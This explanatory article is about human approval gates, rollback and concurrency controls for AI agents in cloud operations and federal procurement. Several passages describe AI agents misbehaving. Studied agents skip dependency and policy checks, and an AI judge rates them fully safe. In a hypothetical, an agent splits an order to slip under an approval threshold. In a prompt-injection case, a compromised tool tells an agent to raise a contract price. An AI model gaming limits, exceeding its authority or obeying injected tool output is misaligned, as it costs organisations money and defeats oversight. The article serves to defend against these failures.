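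AWS Ops Agent, a cloud operations agent known until recently as AWS DevOps Agent, includes dependency checks. According to AWS, it maps dependencies across code repositories to find breaking changes before a developer merges them. It also uses formal proofs to assess whether a change would give an application more permissions than it needs. AWS's *What's new* (2026) lists the agent's possible recommendations, which range from "BLOCK" to "Standard Deployment" and include "Insufficient Data". An "Insufficient Data" result, like a failed lookup, should not count as a pass.

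The dependency check should not be left to the agent. A gate can require it before a change is executed, whichever model is used. Akshathala, Adnan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran a cloud agent three times in each of three simulated scenarios. In one, the agent had to close public access to a storage bucket without cutting off authorised services. It completed the task every time but never looked up the dependencies first. In a cost-cutting scenario, it always looked them up but consulted company policy in only a third of the runs. The tests used GPT-4o, which current models far surpass, so the rates are weak evidence about today's agents.

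The study's third scenario also supports using fixed code for such checks. An AI judge that read the logs gave the agents 100% for safety, but rule-based analysis found that they had never consulted policy before acting and had changed production machines that the safeguards should have protected.

### Two deletions that are safe only separately

Suppose a company has an archive database with a single backup. Nobody has connected to the database for a year, but the company must keep the data. One agent looks for unused databases, and another clears out old backups. Both follow the sensible rule of deleting something only if another copy of the data exists.

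| Change | What remains | Can the company recover the data? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the database | The backup | Yes |
| Delete the backup | The database | Yes |
| Delete both | Nothing | No |

One agent asks to delete a database to save money, and another asks to delete its backup for the same reason. At 10:00 the first agent's check finds the backup and the second agent's check finds the database, so both requests pass. Two engineers reviewing the requests separately would each see a reasonable saving and a copy that still exists. By 10:10 both copies have been deleted and the data is lost.

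Repeating the check just before each deletion helps, but it can still fail because a cloud database can take several minutes to delete and may appear in the inventory during that time. The check must count anything being deleted as already gone. A better check tests the state that would result from the new request plus every change already approved or running. If the database deletion came first, the backup would then count as the last copy and the gate would block its deletion.

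Someone also has to write a condition that covers both resources, such as "at least one recoverable copy of the archive must remain". A disruption budget does this for identical pods with one shared count. Databases and backups are different kinds of resource, often managed by different teams, so there may be no one responsible for a rule that covers both.

### Checking an infrastructure plan

Many teams describe their servers, networks and databases in text files and use a tool such as Terraform to make their cloud resources match. Before changing anything, Terraform can produce a plan that lists what it would create, modify, delete or replace. A policy engine can check the whole set of planned changes against rules. One rule might refuse any plan that deletes a production database, and another might hold any plan that removes more than five resources.

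The plan is especially useful for finding deletions that look like edits. If someone turns on storage encryption for an existing, unencrypted AWS database, Terraform plans to delete the database and create a new, empty one. The change is one line in the configuration file and looks like a security improvement, but the plan lists it as a replacement, so a rule can block it.

Terraform can save a plan and later apply exactly that version, but it won't apply it if its record of the infrastructure has changed since. This prevents some stale approvals from being used, but it can miss changes someone made by hand in the cloud console, because the record may not include them. A wrong record also produces a wrong plan, as happened when Alexey Grigorev lost his course database. A plan check therefore needs to inspect the live system separately before it allows a deletion.

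### Change windows

A change window restricts changes to certain hours, usually when traffic is low and engineers are available. Argo CD, one of the tools that Podala Narasimha suggests for applying merged changes, can block or allow updates on a schedule. The gate should check the schedule when the change runs, because an engineer might approve a change on a quiet Sunday and the agent might apply it at Monday's peak. Enough time must also remain in the window to make the change and undo it. A 40-minute update that would take 30 minutes to reverse should start at least 70 minutes before the window closes.

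Change windows reduce the harm mistakes cause but don't make them less frequent. They also cause changes to pile up, so ten may go live in the same hour and a failure could come from any of them. Incident repairs usually cannot wait for a window, so an agent that handles incidents needs an exception. A narrow exception, such as permission to restart a service or restore its previous version, leaves less room for misuse than a general right to make emergency changes.

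### How AWS and Microsoft ask for approval

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* advises companies to sort their agents' actions into three tiers. Autonomous actions are low-risk and reversible, and run without human involvement. Notify actions are medium-risk and proceed with operators aware of them. Approve actions are high-risk or irreversible and wait for explicit permission. The notify tier, like human-on-the-loop oversight, suits only actions that people can reverse without unacceptable losses.

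AWS recommends enforcing the tiers in a policy engine at the gateway. Its own engine allows or denies each request, according to *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), so a company still has to build the part that holds a request and finds an approver. If nobody responds in time, AWS suggests trying a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default. The safe default for a deletion is to refuse it, but the choice is harder for a restart during an outage because doing nothing also costs money.

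AWS Ops Agent is stricter than the tiers. It has been able to change customers' resources since 25 August 2026, but this ability is off by default. When a customer turns it on, the agent proposes the exact operation, the target and the steps to undo it, and AWS states that nothing runs until the customer approves.

*I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* (Takayama, 2026) describes an early test that shows how the agent's permissions work. The standard role that AWS creates for the agent sets the upper limit, allowing almost everything outside identity and account management. After each approval, the agent receives temporary credentials for only the approved operation and resources, and the operation must be on a list that AWS maintains. The agent could not restore a deleted firewall rule because that operation was not on the list. It did add a missing network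 route after Takayama clicked "Approve", and the broken application recovered.

According to the AWS guide that Takayama quotes, the agent will not delete resources such as databases, even if the role permits it and the operator approves. Operators have to delete these resources with their own credentials. This keeps the agent from deleting them by mistake, but operators then work without the agent's safety checks, so the account still needs a separate dependency check. Since 2 December, AWS has also documented plans that operators run one stage at a time and can stop or roll back (AWS, *Document history*, 2026).

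Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent has a Review mode, in which it asks for approval before acting, and an Autonomous mode, in which it acts and then reports. Microsoft's *Run modes* lists Review as the default for the agent but Autonomous as the default for each incident response plan and scheduled task. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents, so a team following this advice has to change the setting on its response plans. The approval buttons cover only operations on Azure infrastructure, so emails and Teams messages go out without approval unless the team adds other controls.

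Only designated administrators can approve. If the agent lacks permission for an operation, it asks to use the user's access temporarily. The agent's permissions are therefore a weaker limit than they appear, since one click can extend them.

Microsoft suggests observing the agent for two to four weeks and then switching triggers to Autonomous where people consistently approved its proposals. This record can mislead even if reviewers read every request carefully, because the same alert can lead to different actions. Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* explains that the same symptom may lead to a restart one time and a larger server the next. A month of approved restarts doesn't show whether the agent's first resize would be appropriate. It would be safer to let the agent take one action on one system without approval than to let it take every action that follows a given alert.

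AWS chief executive Matt Garman told the company's annual conference in Las Vegas that approving agents' actions one by one limits their usefulness, according to inside-it.ch's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen*. A new service, AWS Greenlight, is meant to derive rules from a company's processes, security policies and agents' past behaviour, then enforce them outside the environment where the agents run. If an agent has been exceeding its authority unnoticed, rules based on its behaviour could permanently allow it to do so, so people would still have to review the rules even if they stopped approving individual actions.

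### Rollback instead of approval

*From Reactive to Autonomous* (Malik, 2026) describes 18 months of work on a cloud network with more than 12 million devices and about 3,000 incidents a day. If each incident produced one request and a proper review took four minutes, reviewing the requests would take 200 hours a day. Malik's system instead limits what each agent can affect and reverses changes that go wrong.

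In the companion paper's design, an agent can work only on devices in its assigned area, and the system caps how often it acts and how many devices it affects at once. The system saves a device's configuration before changing it, then monitors the device's health and automatically restores the old configuration if the health checks fail. An agent first only gives advice, then acts with approval, and then gains independence one category of incident at a time. If its failure rate in a category rises too far, the system moves it back a level. As agents gain independence, most repairs stop needing approval, but people still decide on any repair whose possible impact exceeds the threshold.

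Agents resolved 96.6% of qualifying incidents without a person and caused no incidents in the two most severe categories. The incidents they resolved alone took 5 minutes on average, compared with 10.2 hours for common incidents at the start. That comparison exaggerates the improvement because the qualifying incidents were well understood. The safety record is more impressive, though it depends partly on the network's spare equipment. Malik reports that at most just under 5% of repairs were unnecessary and that none of these affected customers. An unneeded restart is harmless when another device carries the traffic, but the same error rate would be alarming for database deletions.

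The earlier formula for the risk threshold can show when rollback makes approval unnecessary. With rollback in place, the loss from a wrong action is

L = r × t + I

where r is the loss per minute, t is the number of minutes until someone or something detects the fault and finishes reversing it, and I is the damage that reversal cannot repair. With the same error rate, detection rate and $40 review cost as in the first example of that formula, approval pays when L is above about $3,333. The figures below are invented for illustration.

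| Change | r × t | I | L | Does approval pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a switch that has a working spare | $50 × 5 | $0 | $250 | No |
| Change checkout settings for every customer | $2,000 × 5 | $0 | $10,000 | Yes |
| Try the same settings on 1% of customers | $20 × 5 | $0 | $100 | No |
| Delete the only copy of a database | Reversal impossible | $1 million | $1 million | Yes |

The third row is a staged rollout, in which a change reaches a small group first and spreads only if nothing goes wrong. Malik grants the agent authority in stages, and staging the changes as well would reduce the loss from each mistake. A staged rollout works only if the fault shows up in the small group, and an error that affects one bank's cards might not show up among 1% of customers.

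Delay can also make rollback the better choice. If an outage costs $500 a minute and an approver takes ten minutes to respond, the review costs $5,000 instead of $40, and approval pays only when L is above about $417,000. This is the strongest argument for Malik's approach, because agents that repair networks mostly act when something is already broken.

But t can be much longer than five minutes, because some faults, such as a slow memory leak or a setting that breaks a monthly job, appear only after the health checks have ended. A change can also disable the means of reversing it. In October 2021, a maintenance command disconnected Facebook's data centres from one another after a bug in an automatic audit prevented it from blocking the command. Engineers could not connect remotely to undo the change, so they had to go to the sites in person. The outage lasted about six hours. For a network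 change, rollback is a fair substitute only if it works when the network is down. For instance, each device could restore its old settings unless it receives a confirmation within a few minutes.

I is larger when a change affects data. If a faulty update starts corrupting orders at 2:00 and monitoring detects it at 2:20, going back to the old software does not repair the orders. Restoring a backup from 2:00 repairs them but loses every order placed since. Rollback does not help once private data has left the company or the last copy of an encryption key is gone. Malik's rule that every action must be reversible would keep the agent from taking such actions, provided that someone has tested the reversal rather than assumed it works.

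Read strictly, that rule would also exclude the restart of the checkout service, because a restart has no earlier state to return to and any requests that a pod drops are lost. The restart is safe if enough other copies keep working. A production restart that replaces five healthy copies one at a time could reasonably run without approval, although Podala Narasimha's tiers would require it. If two copies have already failed, the agent should stop and ask for approval, because the next restart could leave only two running.

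## Spending authority, funds and conflict checks on a public purchase

A cloud team can often reverse a bad change by itself, but an agency that places a bad order may have to pay the supplier to cancel it. Most checks in public purchasing therefore come before anyone signs or pays.

Suppose a field office of a US federal agency asks its AI agent to buy 40 tablets for inspectors at $1,150 each, or $46,000. The main rules for this purchase are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which the government is rewriting. According to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), nearly all agencies have adopted the new text through formal deviations from the old one. By September 2026 the government had proposed eight of the 12 rules needed to make the change permanent, but had given no date for the final versions.

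### Which checks can software decide?

Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, propose a test for whether software can enforce a rule r before an action. The rule qualifies if

O(r) ∧ D(r) ∧ T(r)

where ∧ means "and". O means that software can observe the relevant fact in time, D that the rule is clear enough to decide automatically, and T that the check can come early enough to reduce the risk without defeating the task. If a rule fails this test but leaves good evidence, auditors can check it afterwards. If it depends on values or context, people have to judge it.

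Applied to the tablets, the test gives roughly this division:

| Check | What a policy engine can decide | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Whether the same item is in stock or on order | Whether the inspectors need 40 tablets |
| Funds | Whether enough money remains and is still valid | Whether an unusual purchase fits the purpose of the money |
| Authority | Whether the total is within the signer's limit | Signing the contract |
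| Supplier | Whether the supplier is on an exclusion list | Whether a new company is a front for an excluded one |
| Conflict of interest | Whether an official has declared a link to the supplier | Undeclared links and borderline cases |
| Separate roles | Whether different people requested, approved and paid | Whether those people acted independently |
| Payment | Whether the order, receipt and invoice agree | Whether the tablets arrived and work |

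### Need, funds and authority

A search for duplicates can miss a match when records describe the same item differently. If another employee has already ordered the same devices under the description "mobile inspection hardware", a search for "tablets" will not find them. Product codes and delivery addresses are more reliable than descriptions. A match should put the request on hold rather than deny it, because the tablets in stock may belong to another team.

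The funds check has a legal basis in the Antideficiency Act, which prohibits federal employees from committing more money than Congress has made available, or committing it before Congress provides it. The Department of Energy's *Part 1* (2025), a copy of the regulation's new opening part, makes the contracting officer responsible for ensuring that funds are available before signing.

The account balance can overstate what an office has left to spend. If it shows $50,000 but the office has ordered $10,000 of furniture that it has not yet paid for, only $40,000 is left, and the gate should refuse an order for tablets that costs more than that. Most federal money also has a set purpose and an expiry date. An unspent $60,000 for salaries cannot pay for new equipment, and neither can money that has expired.

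An AI agent could commit its agency to an unknown expense with one click, because some online software terms require the customer to cover the supplier's legal losses without limit. *FAR Overhaul*, the new text on commercial purchases, automatically applies a clause on unauthorised obligations to even the smallest purchases. The clause makes such a promise unenforceable against the government, even if the agency's approval gate never checks the terms.

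The next step is delegated authority, where the law most clearly requires a person. Only contracting officers may sign, administer or terminate federal contracts, and each can commit the government only within written limits. The Federal Highway Administration defines a contracting officer's warrant as a written appointment issued to a qualified federal employee, so an agent cannot hold one. The agent can collect quotes and draft the order, but an officer with a high enough limit has to sign it. If the agent sent the order without that authority, the supplier might deliver 40 tablets and have no enforceable contract unless an official later ratified the purchase.

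The older text of the rule, *1.602-1 Authority*, requires agencies to make the limits on each officer's authority readily available to the public and to staff, so a gate's builder should be able to get the correct limits easily. Keeping them current is harder, because officers change jobs and lose warrants.

Small purchases require fewer checks. The micro-purchase threshold rose from $10,000 to $15,000 on 1 October 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). Up to this amount, a contracting officer or another appointed employee can buy without seeking competing quotes if the price seems reasonable, usually with a government purchase card. The rules discourage routine price checks on these purchases because checking may cost more than it saves.

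*Table of effective dates for MPT and SAT* lists micro-purchase thresholds below $15,000 for some construction ($2,000) and some services ($2,500), and higher ones for emergencies. A gate that checked only the $15,000 limit could wrongly treat a $4,000 cleaning job as a micro-purchase. The gate also has to count the full value of a deal. Under the new text, a $12,000 software licence with two optional renewals at the same price counts as $36,000.

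The tablets cost well over the threshold. For a purchase of this size, a contracting officer who approaches suppliers directly must ask at least three for quotes. This takes time, which gives both people and agents a reason to look for a way around the threshold.

### The supplier and the people choosing it

The government's System for Award Management lists companies and individuals excluded from federal contracts. Under the regulation's long-standing rules, contracting officers check this list when offers arrive and again immediately before the award. The second check can catch suppliers added to the list after the first.

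Software should search exclusion records by the supplier's official identifier, since companies can have similar names. But an excluded owner can register a new company and get a new identifier, so managers, addresses or equipment shared with an excluded company are reasons to send the case to a person. An agency head can permit a purchase from an excluded supplier for a compelling reason, but software should not make that decision.

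An eligible supplier can still offer a forbidden product. *FAR Overhaul* applies the government's security bans even to micro-purchases, unless an exception or waiver applies, so the gate must check the tablet model as well as the supplier.

Checks for conflicts of interest are harder to automate. Federal criminal law bars employees from taking part personally and substantially in a contract decision that would affect their own finances or those of a spouse or minor child, among others. Many employees who work on contracts file annual financial disclosures. A policy engine can search these for the supplier and its parent company, and reassign the purchase if it finds either.

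An undeclared interest fails the first part of Koch and Wellbrock's test because software cannot observe it. An official whose brother owns the tablet dealer, for example, may have to step aside even if the disclosure form doesn't mention the brother. Asking each official to declare any link to the supplier before every large purchase would catch some of these cases, but it depends on honest answers. An ethics officer would have to decide difficult cases.

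The company that built the agent can also have a financial interest in the purchase. If it sells tablets or takes a fee from dealers, its software should not rank the offers without an independent review. Koch and Wellbrock likewise leave the fairness of supplier rankings to human judgement and later audits.

### From the signed order to the payment

An agency may still have time to cancel an order after sending it. Under *FAR Overhaul*, a purchase order is an offer, and the agency can withdraw it until the supplier accepts it in writing or performs a substantial part of it. A supplier may accept by email within minutes, so the agency should not count on this period as a substitute for checks before the order.

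Different people should request the tablets, approve the order and approve the payment, so that no single person can invent a need and pay a friend to meet it. Software can refuse a payment if the same person appears in two of these roles. It also has to trace each agent to the employee who controls it. Otherwise, one employee could fill all three roles with agents that appear in the log as separate identities.

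Before paying, the agency compares the order, the record of what arrived and the invoice, a comparison that software does very well. Suppose the supplier delivers 38 tablets but bills for 40. The gate should allow payment of $43,700 (38 × $1,150) and hold the other $2,300.

But the receipt has to come from someone who has seen the delivery. If the agent records 40 tablets as received because the dealer emailed to say they had shipped, the three documents will agree and the agency will overpay. The official who certifies an improper payment can be personally liable for it, and so has a strong reason to ask for better evidence.

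With a purchase card, the bank usually pays the supplier before anyone at the agency has compared the documents, so the comparison can support a refund claim but cannot stop the payment. The checks on funds, authority and supplier therefore matter more for card purchases.

### How four small orders avoid a large approval

Suppose the agency lets an AI agent place orders of up to $15,000 under an authorised employee's name. The field office tells the agent to get the 40 tablets by Friday. The gate holds the $46,000 order, so the agent splits it into four $11,500 orders of ten tablets each.

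An agent could do this without bad intent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn of specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically meets its goal but defeats the purpose. An agent that treats the refusal as a technical obstacle could easily respond by placing smaller orders.

*FAR Overhaul* forbids dividing a requirement merely to use a specific procedure. A limit on each order cannot enforce this ban, but a cumulative limit can. The gate holds an order when

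a + S > M

where a is the new order, S is the total of related orders over the past 30 days, including those still waiting, and M is the limit.

| Order | Amount | Limit on each order | 30-day total | Cumulative limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 10 tablets | $11,500 | Pass | $11,500 | Pass |
| Tuesday, 10 tablets | $11,500 | Pass | $23,000 | Hold |
| Wednesday, 10 tablets | $11,500 | Pass | $34,500 | Hold |
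| Thursday, 10 tablets | $11,500 | Pass | $46,000 | Hold |

The result depends on which orders count as related. If the gate adds up only orders from the same supplier, the agent can buy from four dealers and keep each total at $11,500. If it adds up only orders for the same need, the agent can describe the tablets in four different ways. The gate should therefore keep one total per supplier and another per need, and hold the order if either exceeds the limit. A single total that counts only orders matching on both would be the easiest to avoid.

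Splitting a purchase across dealers is especially hard to spot because the rules also require agencies to distribute micro-purchases equitably among suppliers where practicable, so four orders from four dealers could look like good practice.

If the period is a calendar month, the agent could order on 31 March and again on 1 April. A rolling 30-day period prevents this but misses orders placed five weeks apart. A full year would catch more split orders but would also hold many ordinary repeat purchases, such as printer supplies.

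For repeat purchases, the regulation allows blanket purchase agreements, which are a kind of charge account with a supplier. Each agreement must set a limit for each purchase and list the people who may order, and it can also set a total for the whole period. An agent could place orders under one with much less risk, because someone with authority has already considered the combined amount.

In the table, the gate catches the split only after the agency has bought the first ten tablets. It could catch it earlier by linking every order to the original request for 40. The gate should also compare later requests with recent refusals, since the refused $46,000 order is useful evidence too.

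A person still has to decide whether a held order breaks the ban on splitting purchases. Software can show that the total exceeds the limit, but that decision depends on why someone divided the purchase. The office may, for example, have hired ten more inspectors on Tuesday and have a separate need for ten more tablets.

### A confused deputy in the purchasing office

A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone with less authority tricks into using its powers for them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical case in procurement. An organisation gives an agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only at deployment. Other agents gradually come to trust whatever this agent produces.

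An attacker then takes over a low-risk tool that the agent uses. The attacker uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step.

Suppose the compromised tool is a currency converter, and its output includes an instruction to raise the price of the tablets to $1,650. The agent amends the contract, then approves an invoice for 40 × $1,650 = $66,000. The agency loses $20,000, although the order, receipt and invoice match. Comparing documents protects the agency only if the same agent cannot both alter the contract and approve the payment.

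A gate that checks only whether the procurement agent may approve payments would miss this attack. It also needs to check where the instruction came from and what that source is authorized to do. A currency converter has no authority to change a price, so the agent shouldn't be able to use its own authority to change one on the converter's instruction. Software often cannot identify which piece of text led an agent to act, so it is safer to deny the agent access to the credentials for contracts and payments.

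The agencies recommend dividing the work among separate roles, which they call "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator". In purchasing, a reader could open quotes and invoices but not change anything, while an actuator could send an approved order but not read a supplier's email. An attacker who controls the text of a quote would then reach only the reader. The agencies also want to stop AI agents from changing their own privileges and to set an expiry date for any delegated power.

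This division would not stop every attack. The agency could still overpay if the reader passes on a false price and the actuator uses it, so the actuator's gate should take the price from the signed contract.

### Approval tokens and snapshots

Koch and Wellbrock apply their test to a company's procurement agent in a worked scenario from April 2026, which they did not evaluate experimentally. The agent first extracts the requester, amount, urgency and category from the request. It then looks up approved suppliers, catalogue terms, contract limits and the current budget, and calculates whether the requester has enough authority. If the amount is above a threshold or the case is exceptional, the agent pauses until a person issues an approval token. It sends the order only after the policy checks succeed.

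The system also saves a record of the evidence behind the order. For the tablets, this would include:

- the agent's identity and the authority it was using
- the version of the policy and the decision it produced
- a hash of the budget snapshot and the version number of the supplier list
- the exact supplier, items and amount
- the approval token and the purchase order number

The scenario includes three failures. In the first, the agent uses an outdated supplier record and sends an order to a company that is no longer approved. The order looks valid because the system did not recheck the supplier list when the order was sent. In the second, the system saves the approval token without recording who issued it or what they saw, so nobody can prove that the purchase was proper, even if it was. In the third, a rule blocks every supplier outside the catalogue, including one the organisation needs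 in an emergency.

A snapshot helps explain a decision afterwards, but it does not stop an approval from going stale, so the gate has to check the funds and the supplier again just before the agent sends the order.

In this second test, the gate should check whether the current balance still covers $46,000 and whether this supplier is still eligible. Only the items, price and supplier need to match exactly. The budget's hash changes whenever anyone in the office buys something, so requiring it to match would cancel almost every approval.

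Prices can also go out of date. *FAR Overhaul* lets contracting officers rely on a standing price quotation instead of asking for a new one, but they must confirm before the award that the price is current and reasonable. An agent could fetch the current price, while the officer decides whether it is reasonable.

### Albania's Diella

Albania's Diella is probably the best-known attempt to give an AI system a role in public purchasing. According to MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?*, the government presented it in September 2025 as its "minister" of public procurement. It was previously a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services.

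Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* reported that Prime Minister Edi Rama said Diella would manage and award all public tenders, and that the government had given no details of human oversight. MIR Online, however, says procurement will not be delegated exclusively to Diella.

Later statements describe a system still in preparation. In March 2026, Rama set 2027 as the target for completing the modernisation of procurement with AI (NOA, *Anëtarësimi në BE/ Rama*, 2026). On 17 November 2026, the public broadcaster's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (Kokonozi, 2026) reported that a second assistant, Gjoni, would soon join Diella.

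The November plans also give AI a more modest role than awarding every tender. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reports that AI will analyse risks and prepare documents, while Diella will manage a virtual file for each business so that bidders don't have to keep gathering the same paperwork. Rama said work to set up the new system was beginning. None of these reports describes a tender that Diella has awarded or blocked.

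The Ministry of Internal Affairs signed a contract worth more than €2.1 million for blank passports, identity cards and related maintenance, according to Albeu's *Ministry of Internal Affairs signs contract worth over 2.1 million euros*. It chose the supplier through negotiations without publishing a contract notice. A system that only compared bids in open tenders would have had little to check in this purchase.

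Rama now says people will be able to check the whole process manually. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him as saying that it "will not be closed off on Diella's screen". Manual checks by losing bidders could work as a gate, but only if the public body delays signing the contract until they have had time to object. EU law generally requires a public body to wait at least ten days before signing a larger contract. If Albania's bidders can check the process only after the contract is signed, they may expose a bad award too late to prevent it.

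Rama has described Diella as having no personal interests, but the people who maintain it can have them. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for a scheme to misappropriate funds. According to the headline of 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, the agency that created Diella is under investigation over manipulated tenders. An investigation does not prove wrongdoing, but it shows why a conflict check should include the people who can change the system's rules or data.

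### Kosovo's automatic funds check

Kosovo already runs a less ambitious gate on real purchases, using fixed rules instead of AI. Osman Vishaj, board chair of the country's procurement regulator, describes it in Albeu's *Kosovo prepares to modernize public procurement*.

When an official prepares a purchase, the electronic procurement system checks the treasury's records for available funds. When the official publishes the tender, the system reserves the money until the procedure ends. If the official cancels before signing a contract, the system notifies the treasury.

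Reserving the money is safer than checking the balance once at the start, because a tender can take months and the balance may change in that time. The reserved money should still be available when the official signs, but it will fall short if the winning bid is higher than the reserved amount. However, a slow tender or an estimate that is too high can tie up money that another project needs.

Vishaj said public bodies signed about 30% to 35% fewer contracts in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and he attributed the drop to the link with the treasury. But he also mentioned technical and coordination difficulties, which could have delayed properly funded purchases. He did not say how many purchases the system stopped for lack of money, so the drop cannot be used to measure how much overspending the system prevented.

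## Keeping a budget check valid when many agents buy at once

When several agents share a budget, one can spend the money after another has checked that funds are available but before it has made its purchase. Kosovo's procurement system guards against this by reserving the money. Peng and Wu (2026) study the problem for AI agents in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* and test several remedies with a prototype called MasuGate.

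### Two correct checks and one overspent budget

In their example, a team is allowed to spend up to 10 credits a day and has already spent 9. Two agents each ask to transfer 1 credit, one from Alice's account and one from Bob's.

| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Team's spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check passes, since 9 + 1 = 10 | | 9 |
| 2 | | Check passes, since 9 + 1 = 10 | 9 |
| 3 | Transfers 1 credit | | 10 |
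| 4 | | Transfers 1 credit | 11 |

Peng and Wu call this stale authorisation, meaning that the system acts on a permission after the facts behind it have changed. Each check was correct when it ran and neither agent misbehaved, so a more capable model would not fix the problem. A database's usual protection against conflicting changes may also miss it, because the agents take money from different accounts and the transfers conflict only through the team's total.

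The same race occurs in real agent software. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collected 110 reports about agents' running costs from public issue trackers and attributed 11 of them to this kind of race, although a second rater agreed only moderately with the categories. Khan then reproduced the race with three simultaneous calls to Claude Haiku 4.5. Each call cost 0.023 cents, and the shared limit was 0.060 cents. All three calls passed the check before any of them had recorded its cost, so the total reached 0.069 cents in all 30 trials. When a lock combined checking the budget and reserving the money into a single step, no trial exceeded the limit. The trials were nearly identical by design, so they show how the race causes overspending but not how often it occurs.

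Showing agents the balance reduces overspending but doesn't reliably prevent it. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) gave teams of agents running GPT-6 Sol a shared limit of 20 commands. All five ordinary teams exceeded it, running 57 to 72 commands each. When agents could see the live count, the median fell from 70 to 29, but four of the five teams still went over. When software refused the 21st command, every team stopped at 20, and average progress on the task did not fall. Five runs per version is a small sample, but a limit enforced in code should hold in repeat runs too.

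### When the approval takes hours

Human review makes the gap between the budget check and the purchase much longer. Suppose a team has spent 9 of its 10 credits when agent A's request to spend 1 credit goes to a manager at 10:00. Agent B spends the last credit at 10:20. At 10:30 the manager approves A's purchase on a screen that still shows 9 credits spent. If the software treats this approval as permission to spend, the total reaches 11. The manager's decision was sensible given the figure shown, but the approval relied on an outdated total.

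If competing orders arrive at random at an average rate λ, the chance that at least one arrives during a gap of length t is

1 − e^(−λt)

If competing orders arrive at an average of one an hour, the chance that at least one arrives during the gap is about 0.003% for a gap of a tenth of a second and about 86% for a gap of two hours. An organisation that has never overrun its budget with automatic checks could therefore start overrunning it after adding human approval.

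### Policy-state serializability

Peng and Wu define a correctness condition called policy-state serializability. The outcome of many overlapping requests must match the outcome of handling them one at a time, in some order, with each check using the state that the previous request left behind. As a recurrence:

dᵢ = Pᵢ(rᵢ, Qᵢ(Sᵢ, rᵢ))

Sᵢ₊₁ = Eᵢ(Sᵢ, rᵢ) if dᵢ is "allow", and Sᵢ if dᵢ is "deny"

Here rᵢ is the request and Sᵢ is the state just before it, such as the money spent and the stock left. Qᵢ extracts the facts the rule needs, and Pᵢ is the rule, which returns the decision dᵢ. Eᵢ is the change the action makes.

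In the example, the state starts at 9. If A comes first, 9 + 1 is within the limit, so the gate allows the transfer and the state becomes 10. B's transfer would then bring the state to 11, which is over the limit, so the gate denies it and the state stays at 10. If B comes first, B gets the credit and A does not. Neither order ends at 11, so the sequence in the table above violates the condition.

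The order must also be consistent with real time. If A's purchase finished before B's request began, A must come first. If the two overlap, either order is acceptable, so a team that cares who gets the last credit needs a separate priority rule.

To meet the condition, software has to protect the check and the spending together. If it locks the budget only during each check, the agents check in turn, but both still read 9 because neither has spent anything yet. If it locks the budget only during the spending, the transfers happen in turn, but both rely on permissions granted earlier. B reads 10 only if A's lock covers the whole sequence of reading, deciding and spending.

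MasuGate decides what to lock using declarations from the software that holds the data, which the paper calls a provider. The provider declares which shared facts each rule reads and which ones each action changes. Both transfers in the example name the team's budget, so MasuGate treats them as conflicting even though they involve different accounts. Another team's order names a different budget, so it can run at the same time.

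### Locks, rechecks, holds and reservations

Suppose agent A's request for 1 credit is waiting for the manager. Agent B wants 1 credit from the same budget, and agent C wants to buy something for another team.

A global lock lets only one request at a time through the whole system. If the gate keeps the lock during the review, nobody can take A's credit, but B and C both have to wait for the manager. C's wait is unnecessary because its purchase has nothing to do with A's. If the gate releases the lock during the review, it must check the budget again afterwards.

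With a recheck, other requests can spend from the budget while the manager reviews A. When the manager approves A, the gate repeats the budget check in the same protected step as the spending. In this case, C and B both go ahead during the review and B takes the last credit, so the gate refuses A despite the approval. The budget is not overspent, but the manager's time was wasted and someone has to find the money elsewhere. This outcome still satisfies policy-state serializability, which covers only finished requests and does not guarantee that an approved purchase will go through.

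A hold locks only the affected budget until the manager decides, so C goes ahead while B waits. If the manager approves A's purchase, the gate refuses B. If the manager rejects it, B gets the credit. The drawback is that B has to wait even when there is plenty of money for both.

A reservation sets aside only the amount that A needs. The gate calculates

available = limit − spent − reserved

With 9 credits spent and 1 reserved, none are available, so the gate refuses B at once. If the manager later rejects A's purchase, the reserved credit returns to the budget, but B has to ask again. If the team had spent only 5 credits, B could have bought immediately.

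Reservations work for things that software can count, such as money or stock. A supplier's eligibility isn't a quantity, so it needs a hold or a recheck. *AID-Guard* (2026) reserves one unit of a quota when it issues a permission and rechecks the agent's authority when the agent uses that permission. In purchasing, the reservation would protect the money and the recheck would cover the supplier's eligibility.

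When the final cost is unknown, the gate has to reserve more than the likely amount. Khan's default method reserved on average 6.2 times the actual cost of a model call, and the median was 2.5 times. Suppose a $100 budget pays for computing jobs that turn out to cost $5 each. If the gate reserves $15 for each job, only six can run at once instead of 20. Similarly, in Khan's locked test, only one of the three calls went ahead, although two would have cost 46 of the 60 units. The gate releases the unused money as jobs finish, so an agent that is refused should try again later.

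An organisation can also divide the budget in advance. Heng gave one agent 14 of the 20 commands and another the remaining six, and none of the five teams went over. The agents don't have to coordinate during the work, but one that has used its share must stop even if another has money left, so this approach suits teams whose needs are predictable.

### What the MasuGate tests found

Peng and Wu tested these remedies on one machine with PostgreSQL, a widely used database, and generally averaged the results over five runs. Scripts sent the requests, and no language model was involved.

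In the first test, 256 requests competed for a team budget with room for 50. A simple check followed by a separate spending step let through 79.4 requests on average, and Cedar, an existing policy engine, let through 80.8. Cedar applied the rule correctly, but it received the balance as part of each request and could not control later changes to it. The global lock, a hand-written database transaction (a group of steps that succeed or fail together) and two versions of MasuGate all let through exactly 50 and refused the other 206.

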